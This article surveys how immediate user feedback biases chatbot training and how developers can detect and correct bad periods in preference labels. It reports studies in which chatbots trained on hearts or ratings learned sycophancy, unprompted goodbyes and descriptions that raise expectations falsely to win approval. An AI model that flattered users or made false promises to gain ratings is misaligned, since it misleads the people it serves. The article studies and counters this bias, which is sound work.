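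OpenAI gives no figures for the bias in its clicks, but Meta has published a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart, using a million answers, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this prediction and the same weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

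| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preference labels, so it reflects their standard. As the weight increased, that standard and the hearts users gave diverged. Safety scores also fell, and the answers became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

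The moment at which users give feedback can bias it. People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye unprompted, sometimes turn after turn. More data from the same users would have contained the same pattern.

This is evidence of bias in hearts, which are absolute ratings from the small minority of users who choose to react. It doesn't show that delay would remove the bias. The newsletter Interconnects AI suggests a different cause. It says flattery probably results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answer. An outsider could judge an answer immediately without feeling flattered, while the user might still feel flattered a week later. Testing this would require varying both who judges the answer and when.

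### Judging after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a chatbot's advice differently when they know its outcome. In the main task, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper cannot see the products' features and has to ask the chatbot, which can see them.

A language model playing the shopper, rather than human raters, provided the training labels. The simulated shopper talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. Depending on the condition, it made this choice either immediately or after learning whether its purchase had the required feature. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks, which covered shopping, restaurants and online courses.

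They measured how well a shopper did with a simple score:

- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- 0 for buying nothing
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

A chatbot based on Llama 2 7B and trained on immediate judgements earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 from simulated shoppers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The shoppers' average score was −0.71, so at least 71% of them had bought a product without the feature. Training on judgements made after the outcome reduced satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average score to 0.18.

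The second experiment had 200 participants, recruited through Prolific. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate judgements and half to one trained with outcomes. Both chatbots were based on Llama 3 8B. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
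|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average shopping score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. A developer who collected ten times as many first ratings would still have missed most of that difference.

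Liang and colleagues attribute this to raters having to predict how the purchase will turn out when they give feedback immediately. The chatbot's description influences that prediction, so training rewards descriptions that raise expectations, whether or not they are true. An outcome that doesn't depend on the description removes the reward for a false promise, even if the outcome is simulated. When a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B simulated outcomes with its own original model instead of a larger one, the shopping score was still positive, at 0.12.

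They also prove a limit on how much a judgement can change because of outcomes the rater hasn't yet seen. If the rater has seen N steps of consequences after the conversation, the unseen part can change the true difference between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose a step is a day, each day counts for 80% as much as the previous one, and daily rewards vary by at most 1 point. The limit is 4 points with no delay, 0.84 after a week and 0.18 after a fortnight. Advice about a pension would need a far longer wait, because its consequences fade slowly and may not begin for decades.

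The experiment with people took about five minutes, so it tested the effect of new information, not of time passing. Whether a television has 8K resolution is unusually easy to check, and participants had no source for it except the chatbot. Much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked so easily. The participants gave absolute ratings, although the training used comparative ones. To check the simulated shoppers, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The majority agreed with the simulation on all ten, but with so few pairs the true agreement rate could still be about 70%.

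Raters can miss faults even when they know the outcome. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with outcomes recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another suitable one cost $770. The shopper learned that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. This purchase scores 770 / 950, or 0.81, on the measure above, but the shopper's rating would not reflect the shortfall, whether given immediately or later.

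### The same people after two years

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) left a longer interval between the labels and the test in *PRISM-X*, for which they brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025. They had used the original ratings to fine-tune two versions of a small Llama model with DPO, one on everyone's preferences together and one that also adapted to each person. Participants talked to both versions, the original model, and a model given a written description of them, without knowing which was which.

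Participants preferred the fine-tuned models, rating the personalised version 5.8 points above the original on a 100-point scale and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking (which includes acting as a friend and claiming shared experiences) by 0.63.

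People rewarded both traits. Among answers of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of relationship-seeking with a rating 1.11 points higher. Multiplying these by how much fine-tuning increased each trait gives about 1.1 and 0.7 rating points. The answers also became more specific, which corresponds to about 2.2 points by the same calculation, so the models also learned something useful from the preference labels.

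Part of the link between flattery and ratings may exist because users who were already enjoying a conversation drew out more flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that when a user became more agreeable, the model tended to become more agreeable in its next message.

In both 2023 and 2025, participants rated answers soon after reading them. Nobody returned to an old answer to say how it had turned out, so the study doesn't test delayed judgement despite the two-year gap. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the long-term effects of flattery either. Their result does suggest that the bias is lasting, so a developer could not remove it by discarding the labels from a bad week. Models trained on labels from 2023 still pleased the same people in 2025 by flattering them more.

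They also tested simulated users, which is relevant to Liang and colleagues' training method. GPT-4o, playing each participant, recovered the broad ranking of the models. But even when it read the participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, whereas the person's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated raters may therefore reveal a bias that most people share but represent individual tastes poorly.

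### The case for immediate feedback

Immediate feedback is cheap and plentiful. Only about one Meta AI message in a thousand receives a heart, but the chatbot sends so many that Han and colleagues could train on 100,000 hearts without paying raters. The feedback also comes from the people the product is for, while expert annotators follow a developer's guidelines.

A click is also tied to one answer. If someone stops using a chatbot after three weeks, the cause could be any of a hundred answers, a rival product or the end of term. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model. In contrast, their predictions of how often users would click the heart, made on 10,000 fixed prompts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the live results for ten versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had been directly trained to get hearts, and the predictions could become less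 reliable once a chatbot learns to exploit them.

New users who marked a ten-percentage-point higher share of answers with a heart also had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users, because enthusiastic people may both give hearts and come back.

A user can see immediately that an answer is in the wrong language or ignores half the question, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Immediate clicks should work best for obvious faults like these. Clicks are weaker evidence about medical advice, because the reader may need weeks to find out whether the answer was right.

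Collecting feedback later has its own problems. People forget what the answer said, many won't reply to a follow-up, and a good recommendation can turn out badly through bad luck. If people judge an answer two weeks later, news from those two weeks can also influence their judgement.

Still, a noisy delayed label can be more useful than a precise but biased one. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the candid answer if they knew how things had turned out. If immediate labels are biased towards the agreeable answer by 0.63 on the reward scale, only 44% of them would favour the candid answer. With delayed labels and a flip rate of 30%, 54% would favour it, which is still a majority. Under the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved, the developer would need about six times as many labels as with no flips. This assumes that the delayed errors favour neither answer, which may be false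 if satisfied users are more likely to reply.

A developer could test whether first reactions favour agreeable answers by asking a random sample of users to compare the same two answers immediately and again after a week. Many users would change their choices through ordinary inconsistency, but about as many should switch in each direction. If 200 of 1,000 choices switched to the candid answer and only 120 to the agreeable one, that would be strong evidence that first reactions favoured agreement. Having outsiders judge some of the pairs would show whether being the person flattered also affects the choice.

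### OpenAI's practice since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. In the shorter statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

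By August, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, according to its post *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI didn't describe the change in the post, but said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. That measure is delayed, but it could share the same bias, since people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

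OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, which was to score answers for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The GPT-4o version used for comparison was released or maintained after the rollback, so the improvement goes beyond undoing the April update.

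This method works on a bias that someone has already identified. A sycophancy score might not have caught the habit of saying goodbye that Meta's chatbot learned. OpenAI also still used immediate reactions to train GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a question. The router's training signals included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

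OpenAI still uses user reports in its testing in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test on cases that users had flagged, in its section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), an update, includes the same kind of test. The Astra card has no separate heading for sycophancy among its safety and alignment tests, though other tests may cover it. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed how much weight clicks now carry in training, or whether it asks users to judge an answer again after they have acted on it.

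## Detecting a bad period in the labels

A developer can compare the labels from a bad period with the labels around it. The bias towards agreeable answers in ChatGPT's clicks was probably present every week, so there would be no unaffected weeks to compare it with. The developer has to prepare for the comparison in advance, because gold items added after someone notices a problem have no earlier results to compare with, and nobody can recover a rater identifier that the labelling page never stored.

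### What to store with each label

The prompt, the two answers and the choice are enough to train a reward model, but searching for periods of temporary rater noise also requires the following details for each label.

| Detail | What it allows an analyst to compare |
|---|---|
| When the answers appeared and when the rater chose | Labels before and after an event; time spent per label |
| Rater identifier | The same person's labels in different weeks |
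| Rater's start date and source of recruitment | New and experienced raters in the same week |
| Version of the page and of the instructions | Labels before and after a redesign or a new rule |
| Exact version and settings of the model behind each answer | Old and new answers judged by the same raters |
| Which answer was on the left | Habits of position, and faults in the randomisation |

*Space Warps* (2015) describes a project that kept most of the data needed to find a bad period in its labels. Volunteers searched telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. For every judgement, the database stored the image, the volunteer, the time and the position of each marker the volunteer placed. It also stored the correct answers for images where these were known. Few public datasets are as complete. Wang and colleagues list 21 earlier crowdsourcing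 datasets, none of which kept the time of each label.

The record should take the page version from the page the rater sees when making the choice, because a programmer's change may reach raters days after its date in the source code. The record should also include changes in pay. In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen treat these as an external influence on quality, in addition to internal influences such as learning and boredom.

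A developer should also ask for the labels that a vendor rejected and the pairs that raters skipped. If the vendor delivers labels only from raters who passed its checks, accuracy in the delivered data can stay level even when the number of raters who fail doubles.

### What each check can detect

Gold questions measure accuracy directly. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, report that crowdsourcing projects typically make 10 to 30% of their questions gold, with little evidence to support the exact share they choose. Workers can learn to recognise gold questions, and some have used programs that answer those correctly and all others at random. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues point out in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that a small pool of gold questions makes recognition easier.

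Gold pairs are usually clear-cut, so they tend to miss bias, but a developer can make them slightly better at exposing it. If tired raters tend to pick the longer answer, the habit will cause errors on gold pairs where the shorter answer is correct but will go unnoticed where the longer one is. Using equal numbers of both kinds lets the developer measure the raters' accuracy and see the direction of their errors.

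Gold items can also change the work they measure. Hettiachchi and colleagues had crowd workers draw boxes around faces in photographs and told them how they had done on each gold item. The best version of this feedback raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with having no gold items. A developer who introduces feedback halfway through a project may therefore mistake the resulting improvement for the end of a bad period.

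The timing of gold items also matters, because a test on a rater's first day cannot detect a lapse in week six. *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision* (Jung and Lease, 2015) compared two ways of using a fixed number of gold items to predict whether a worker's next answer would be correct. The 49 real workers in the data judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. With 15 gold items per worker, putting them all at the start gave 56.1% accurate predictions, while keeping five for later checks gave 58.6%. With 25 or more, the two methods did about equally well. Workers in a similar sample from the same data were right 59% of the time, so always predicting "correct" might have done as well as either method.

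Bragg and colleagues instead used a program to decide when to test each worker, with fewer tests once the evidence strongly suggests that the worker is careful. With real Mechanical Turk workers and in simulations, this scored up to 111% higher than the usual fixed policies on a measure that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. The method is better for removing bad workers than for detecting episodes, because the most trusted raters would get the fewest gold items, leaving little data on them in the week of a major event. It also relies on a model in which a worker who lapses never recovers. A developer who tests adaptively should still give every rater a minimum number of gold items each week.

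If a rater judges the same item twice within the suspect week, inconsistent answers point to noise. If one judgement falls before that week and the other during it, a changed answer could reflect either noise or a new preference. Repeating items won't reveal errors that a rater makes the same way every time.

Frozen reference pairs can reveal a shift that all raters share, which agreement between raters cannot. A useful set includes clear-cut pairs, where noise is easiest to see, and close pairs, where bias is easiest to see. It also needs some pairs whose responses differ in length, caution or tone, because a shift in how raters judge one of these qualities only shows when the responses differ in it. Raters may come to recognise the pairs, so the developer has to rotate which raters see them.

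Response times are free to collect and catch the most obvious careless clicking. Bragg and colleagues describe a project that removed workers who had answered three or more questions in under three seconds each. Combining this check with gold items worked better than using either alone. But practised raters also speed up without losing accuracy, and the careless newcomers on Mechanical Turk in 2020 were slower than the regulars. It helps to divide the time by the length of the answers and to compare each rater with their own earlier pace.

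The share of choices that go to the left-hand answer is another check that requires no extra labels. If the page places the answers at random, that share should be near 50%, regardless of which models are compared or what is in the news. If 5% of labels come from people who always click left, the share rises to 52.5%, which is a clear signal in a week of 10,000 labels from many raters. This check can't detect people who click at random, because they leave the share at 50%.

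### Disagreement with the existing reward model

A developer can use a reward model trained on earlier labels to check every new label without taking up the raters' time. The model gives a probability for each choice, so the developer can calculate how often it should match the raters. If it gives the likelier answer a probability of 80% on every pair, and its probabilities are accurate, it should match about 80% of the labels. If the new answers are closer in quality and the expected rate falls to 70%, an actual rate of 70% is no reason to suspect the raters.

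An actual rate of 60% is harder to interpret. The raters may have become worse, or the reward model may be wrong about a kind of answer missing from its training data. In Meta's chat-character project, agreement dropped by 15 points between two monthly batches, likely because of new material. An automatic filter would have thrown out many of the labels most useful for training the reward model.

To find out which has happened, the developer can first check the frozen pairs. If the reward model still agrees with the raters there as often as before, it is probably misjudging the new answers. The developer can then ask a few experienced raters to judge a sample of the disputed pairs without seeing the original label or the reward model's choice. If they mostly agree with the suspect labels, the reward model is out of date. If they agree with the reward model, the labels are probably wrong, unless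 the experienced raters share a taste that the other raters don't.

### How many gold items a comparison needs

Suppose raters normally get 75% of the gold items right, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 65%. Two choices set the size of the test. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size. The number of gold items needed in each period is

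n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² / (0.75 − 0.65)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The 0.70 is the average of the two accuracies. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.27 and 0.54, so n is 1.81² / 0.01, or about 330.

If one label in ten is a gold item, getting 330 gold items from each period takes 3,300 labels before the event and 3,300 during the episode. A project that collects 1,000 labels a day would have only 200 gold items from a two-day episode, and comparing them with 200 earlier ones would detect the fall slightly less than 60% of the time. If a long calm period has established the normal 75% almost exactly, about 160 items from the suspect period are enough.

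Smaller drops take far more gold items to detect. Detecting a drop from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 gold items in each period, nearly four times as many as a drop twice as large.

The formula treats the items as independent, but answers from the same rater are correlated. If each rater answers ten gold items in a period, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers, the required number of items rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 330 to about 630. This increase applies when different people work in the two periods. Comparing the same raters across both periods removes some of the variation between people and lowers the number required.

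Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for rating individual workers, which is that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a person gives. Someone who gives 400 labels would get 20 gold items. This is too few to say much about one person's bad week, but 17 such raters would together supply enough gold items for one side of the comparison.

### Testing many days and many cohorts

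A developer who doesn't know when an episode began may test each cohort on each day separately. With five cohorts and 60 days, that makes 300 tests, and about 15 would be significant at the 5% level even if no rater had changed. An analyst who searched those 15 dates for news stories that might explain the results would probably find some, because most days have news.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 300 tests, each test then uses a level of 0.017%, and detecting the fall from 75% to 65% takes about 890 gold items per period instead of 330. Another option is to follow each alarm with a second test on fresh gold items. On average, fewer than one of 15 false alarms would recur in a second test at the 5% level. The second test works only while the episode lasts, so the alarm has to come quickly and someone has to act on it.

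Neither correction deals with ordinary weekly swings that affect many raters together. A developer can estimate these swings by running the same test on quiet dates, like the placebo dates on Chatbot Arena, and then raise the threshold until the test rarely flags a quiet date. A developer with a particular event in mind can reduce 300 tests to one by choosing the date, the topic and the direction of the shift before looking at the labels.

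### Fixed reliability: the Dawid-Skene model

Gold items cover only a fraction of the work. When several raters judge each item, their agreement can also reveal who is reliable. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for clinicians who had to classify patients. It estimates the correct labels and the raters' reliability together:

1. Guess the correct label of each item, for example by majority vote.
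2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses. For each correct label, work out how often the rater gives it and how often the rater gives something else. These shares form a small table called a confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item, giving more weight to raters with few errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In the simplest case, a rater with error rate e gets a weight of ln((1 − e) / e). An error rate of 10% gives a weight of 2.2, an error rate of 40% gives 0.4, and a rater who chooses at random gets zero. If the rater with the 10% error rate prefers answer A and two raters with 40% error rates prefer B, A still leads by 2.2 to 0.8, which corresponds to an 80% probability that A is better.

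Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, tested a refined version on real volunteers who looked for exploding stars (supernovae) in telescope images. The test covered 963 images and 1,705 people, and later measurements of the stars' light supplied the correct answers. The method did much better than averaging the volunteers' scores. The confusion matrices also showed that one group of several hundred people almost always answered "not a supernova", while another group almost never did.

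For preference labels, the two categories could be "left is better" and "right is better", and the matrix would show which raters favour one side. Recoding the labels as "longer is better" and "shorter is better" would show which raters have an unusual taste for length. But the model assumes that each pair has one correct answer and that raters make their errors independently, so raters who sincerely hold a minority preference would look unreliable. If all the raters favour longer answers for a week, the method will label the longer answers as correct.

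The fixed matrix gives labels the wrong weights even when a rater is simply careless. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time for nine weeks and then guesses for one week, with the same number of labels each week. The average accuracy is 86%, so every label gets a weight of 1.8. The correct weights are 2.2 for labels from the good weeks and zero for those from the bad week.

The obvious remedy is to fit the model separately to shorter periods. Wang and colleagues tried this on their real platform data, in which one set of tasks usually took a day or less. Dawid-Skene recovered 94.82% of the correct answers when fitted to six months of data at once and 95.18% when fitted to each set separately. Nine of the ten methods that went beyond a majority vote improved in the same way. The gain is small, but it removes about 7% of the errors. Grouping the data by type of task without regard to time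 gave Dawid-Skene only 94.55%, so differences between task types don't seem to explain the improvement. The drawback of short periods is that someone who gives 20 labels in a week provides little evidence about that week.

### Models in which reliability changes

A compromise is to let each rater's reliability change but assume that it usually stays close to its recent value. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, did this with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about a rater's accuracy and reweights them after each label. Suppose there are three equally weighted guesses, 90%, 70% and 50%, so the estimate is 70%. The rater then makes an error. The probability of that error was 10%, 30% and 50% under the three guesses, so their weights become 11%, 33% and 56%, and the estimate falls to 61%.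 Before the next label, the filter shifts each guess slightly at random so that the estimate can follow a rater who improves or declines.

The method doesn't need gold items, because the other raters' labels indicate whether an answer was probably wrong. Donmez and colleagues report that it tracked true accuracy well. However, Jung, Park and Lease (2014) note in *Predicting Next Label Quality* that this evidence came entirely from simulated changes in accuracy.

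Simpson and colleagues let each entry in a rater's confusion matrix drift in small random steps. Their program processes the labels forwards and then backwards, so later labels also inform the estimate for an earlier date. The backward pass is useful for investigating an episode after it has ended, but it cannot help a manager who needs an alarm that day. They applied this model to real labels from the supernova volunteers, but the accuracy comparison above was for the version with fixed confusion matrices.

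Jung and colleagues used real workers and a more flexible rule. Each worker has a hidden score x, which changes from one label to the next:

x(t) = c + φ × x(t − 1) + random noise

The probability of a correct label is the logistic function of the worker's score, x. The number φ controls how much of the last score carries over to the next, and c pushes the score up or down. With c at 0.1 and φ at 0.9, a worker whose score starts at −1 has a 27% chance of being correct. Without noise, that chance rises to 31% and then 35% over the next two labels and levels off near 73%. A negative φ describes someone who alternates between right and wrong answers.

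The model was tested on more than 60 people who judged the relevance of web pages. For each person, it learned from the first ten labels and then predicted, one at a time, whether each remaining label would be correct. Labels produced with its predictions matched the experts' labels 79% of the time, compared with 71% for a method that used only the worker's accuracy so far and 59% for the workers' original labels. The first two figures leave out every case where the predicted probability was between 30% and 70%, so they cover fewer and easier labels than the third. With all cases included, about 65% of the model's predictions were right.

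The model also requires information after each label about whether it was correct, but a developer who had this for every item would not need raters. In a later experiment, Jung and Lease tried to reduce this requirement by using 15 or 25 gold items. They estimated whether the labels on the other items were correct, and gave these estimates less weight the longer it had been since the last gold item. With 15 gold items, this raised accuracy from 58.6% to 61.8%, compared with 80.7% when every label had a gold answer.

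*A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (Bonald and Combes, 2018) describes a method suited to projects that receive labels all day, because it needs only a few numbers per rater. It keeps a running average of how often each rater agrees with the others and converts these averages into error rates. If ten raters each have an error rate of 20%, any two of them agree 68% of the time. If one rater's error rate rises to 40%, that rater agrees with each of the others only 56% of the time, while any two of the others still agree 68% of the time.

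The running average gives more weight to recent labels so that it can follow changes. In a simulation, Bonald and Combes had ten raters whose error rates rose and fell smoothly between 0 and 50%, with a full cycle every 630 tasks or so. The method followed these changes well when each new task had a weight of 3%. At that weight, a task counts half as much after 23 more tasks. A 20-task lapse like the one in the picture-sorting data therefore moves the average less than halfway to its new level. A larger weight makes the average react faster but fluctuate more. Bonald and Combes also used six real datasets, but only for the version with fixed error rates.

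Mou and colleagues tested a neural network that uses an expert's recent record to decide whether the expert or a model should handle the next case. For picture sorting, they used simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of real annotators, and the network did better than a system that ignored time.

All these tests used tasks with a correct answer. In preference data, the models would track how well a rater agrees with a reference, such as gold items or the other raters, and that reference can also shift.

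### Abrupt shifts

Models that assume gradual change spread a sudden drop over many labels. Change-point detection instead looks for a date on which the labels changed abruptly. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) uses a simple version to find when a worker has stopped improving. The method compares the worker's results in the latest window with those in the window just before it. If they differ by more than a threshold, it records a change and starts again with fresh data.

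Window size limits which drops in accuracy this comparison can detect. With 100 gold items in each window and a normal accuracy of 75%, chance alone moves the difference between windows by about 6 points. A threshold of three times that would avoid constant false alarms but miss any measured drop smaller than about 18 points. With 1,000 items in each window, the threshold could be about 6 points, but a short episode would be over before it filled a window.

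A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, needs no fixed window. To look for a fall in accuracy from 75% to 65%, the developer keeps a running total, subtracting 0.14 for each correct gold item and adding 0.34 for each wrong one, without letting the total go below zero. Each step is the logarithm of the result's probability at 65% accuracy divided by its probability at 75%. While accuracy stays at 75%, the total keeps returning to zero, and after a fall it climbs. If the alarm is set at 4, the chart would detect the fall after about 130 gold items on average and give a false alarm roughly once in every 2,500. At 100 gold items a day, that is less than two days' delay and about one false alarm a month. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but increase the false alarms.

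Such detectors are hard to check against human judgement because people often disagree about where a series changes. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), annotators marked 5,781 changes in charts of software speed. For 22% of these, no other annotator marked the same change, and everyone who saw the same chart agreed on only 24%. Annotators in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) could not tell noise from change in 5% of the series. People did better on artificial series with known answers in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020), but in one of these series, two of the five annotators missed a change that the other three found.

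A developer can test the detector better by planting a bad period in old data. For example, they could copy an old log, flip an extra 10% of the choices in one random week, run the detector, and repeat this a few hundred times. The share of planted weeks that the detector finds is its power on that project's data. A second trial could switch some choices to the longer answer, since a detector that finds noise may miss bias. Real shifts may build up or fade more slowly than these simulated ones.

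### Telling four causes apart

An alarm gives a date but no cause. Suppose the share of raters who choose the more cautious medical answer rises from 55% to 63% in one week. There are four possible explanations:

- **Worse raters.** Tired or careless people are picking the longer answer, which is usually the cautious one.
- **Different raters.** Newcomers who judge carefully happen to like caution more.
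- **Different items.** A new model writes better cautious answers, or users are asking about more dangerous subjects.
- **A real change in preference.** The same careful people now want more caution.

These causes leave different patterns in the checks, if each acts alone.

| Cause | Frozen pairs, experienced raters | New and experienced raters, same pairs and week | Gold accuracy | Repeats within the week |
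|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse raters | Change if experienced raters are careless | Differ if newcomers are careless | Falls | Usually fall |
| Different raters | No change | Differ | Normal | Normal |
| Different items | No change | Agree | Normal | Normal on frozen pairs |
| Changed preference | Move in one direction | Both have moved | Normal | Normal |

The order of the checks matters because each rules out one explanation before the next begins. The developer should first check whether the items have changed. If the raters as a group judge the frozen pairs as they did before, but the ordinary labels have changed, the most likely cause is a change in the items. This conclusion is reliable only if the frozen set includes medical pairs whose responses differ in caution.

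If the verdicts on the frozen pairs have changed, the developer should next group the raters by start date. If experienced raters give the same verdicts as before and newcomers give different ones, the newcomers explain the shift. Their accuracy on gold pairs and consistency on repeated pairs then show whether they are careless or have different tastes. The developer should also check who has left, since losing raters who favored bold responses would raise the share of verdicts for cautious ones even if no one's preferences had changed.

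If experienced raters have changed too, repeats can help show whether they have become noisier or changed their preferences. If the flip rate rises from 20% to 30%, matches among repeats within the week will fall from 68% to 58%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 365 repeats from calm weeks and 365 from the suspect week. If a tenth of the raters have instead reversed their preference on these pairs and the flip rate is still 20%, repeats within the week will still match 68% of the time, but repeats that span the start of the week will match 64%. Comparing the clear-cut frozen pairs with the close ones provides a second test.

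A consistent shortcut can look like a changed preference, since a rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choices when shown the same pairs again. Gold pairs in which the longer answer is wrong expose this shortcut. Written reasons can also help. A rater who mentions a specific danger in the bolder answer has probably thought about the choice, although people can invent reasons afterwards.

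The hardest case is when careful, experienced raters have shifted in the same direction on the same pairs. Only later labels can show whether the shift is temporary. If it lasts, the facts about medicine are a better guide than the labels to whether the raters have learned something or acquired a prejudice.

Sometimes the cause of a shift cannot be identified from the records. Without rater identifiers, a pool with half its raters at 55% and half at 71% looks the same as one with every rater at 63%, so it is impossible to tell whether new raters joined or existing ones changed their minds. If no pairs were frozen, an improvement in the cautious answers can look like a new preference for caution. If a page change and a news story arrived on the same day and every rater saw both, their effects cannot be separated, though a shift confined to medical pairs would suggest the news was responsible.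 Causes can also combine, as when a popular new model brings in new people, new prompts and new answers together.

In such cases the developer can still ask experienced raters to judge old pairs on the old page, which would show whether the redesign matters. If the project is about to end, the developer can collect judgements on the frozen pairs for a few more weeks to see whether the shift fades. This would cost a small fraction of what the original labels cost.

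## Correcting for a bad period in reward model training

A developer who suspects that one week's labels are bad can have raters judge some of the pairs again, drop the week's labels, give them less weight, or change the loss to allow for errors. The developer can also add a term to the reward model that accounts for whatever was unusual about the week. The best choice depends on whether the labels are noisy or biased, and on how many labels from other weeks cover the same subjects.

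### The value of a noisy label

A noisy label still contains some information. To see how much, take two answers with a small reward gap s. The Bradley-Terry formula puts the preference for the better one at about 1/2 + s/4. Flips multiply its distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, so the recorded preference is about

1/2 + (1 − 2ε) × s/4

A change in s therefore moves the recorded preference only 1 − 2ε times as far as it would without flips. The variance of the labels stays the same, because the preference is near 50% in both cases. The information in a label is the square of that movement divided by the variance, so a noisy label has (1 − 2ε)² times the information of a clean one. At a flip rate of 20%, that is 0.6², or 36%, so it takes about 2.8 noisy labels to match one clean label. The error bound from Chowdhury and colleagues gives the same ratio.

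Labels on clear-cut pairs lose even more information. When 95% of raters prefer one answer, the estimated reward gap depends on how rarely raters choose the other, and even a low rate of accidentally flipped labels can produce more of those choices than real disagreement does.

| Flip rate | Information left, close pair | Pair with an 80% preference | Pair with a 95% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
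| 10% | 64% | 53% | 25% |
| 20% | 36% | 26% | 10% |
| 30% | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| 40% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

A bad week should be compared with a normal one, since ordinary weeks are noisy too. If the flip rate rises from 20% to 30%, a label on a close pair keeps 16/36, or 44%, of its usual information. Dropping 10,000 such labels would lose as much information as dropping 4,400 ordinary ones. In the earlier example of a batch that was three-quarters random clicks, each label would keep only 6%, so dropping the batch would lose little information.

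Keeping the bad labels at full weight makes the reward gaps too small. If half the labels on some pairs have a 20% flip rate and the other half have none, a true preference of 80% appears as 74%, and the inferred reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Giving the noisy half a weight of 0.6 raises the apparent preference only to 75.5%. Down-weighting limits the random error that the bad labels add, but restoring the full gap also requires correcting for the flips.

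### Diluted and concentrated episodes

An episode does little harm if it supplies only a small share of the labels on every topic, but it can do serious harm if it supplies all the labels on one topic. The table uses the same noise and bias as the first section's example.

| Error during the episode | True preference for the better answer | Episode has 10% of the topic's labels | Episode has all of them |
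|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels flip | 80% | 79% | 68% |
| Bias of 0.63 against the better answer | 60% | 58% | 44% |

With the bias in the second row, the preference reverses once the episode supplies about 64% of the topic's labels. Closer pairs reverse at a smaller share, about 13% if the true preference is 52%.

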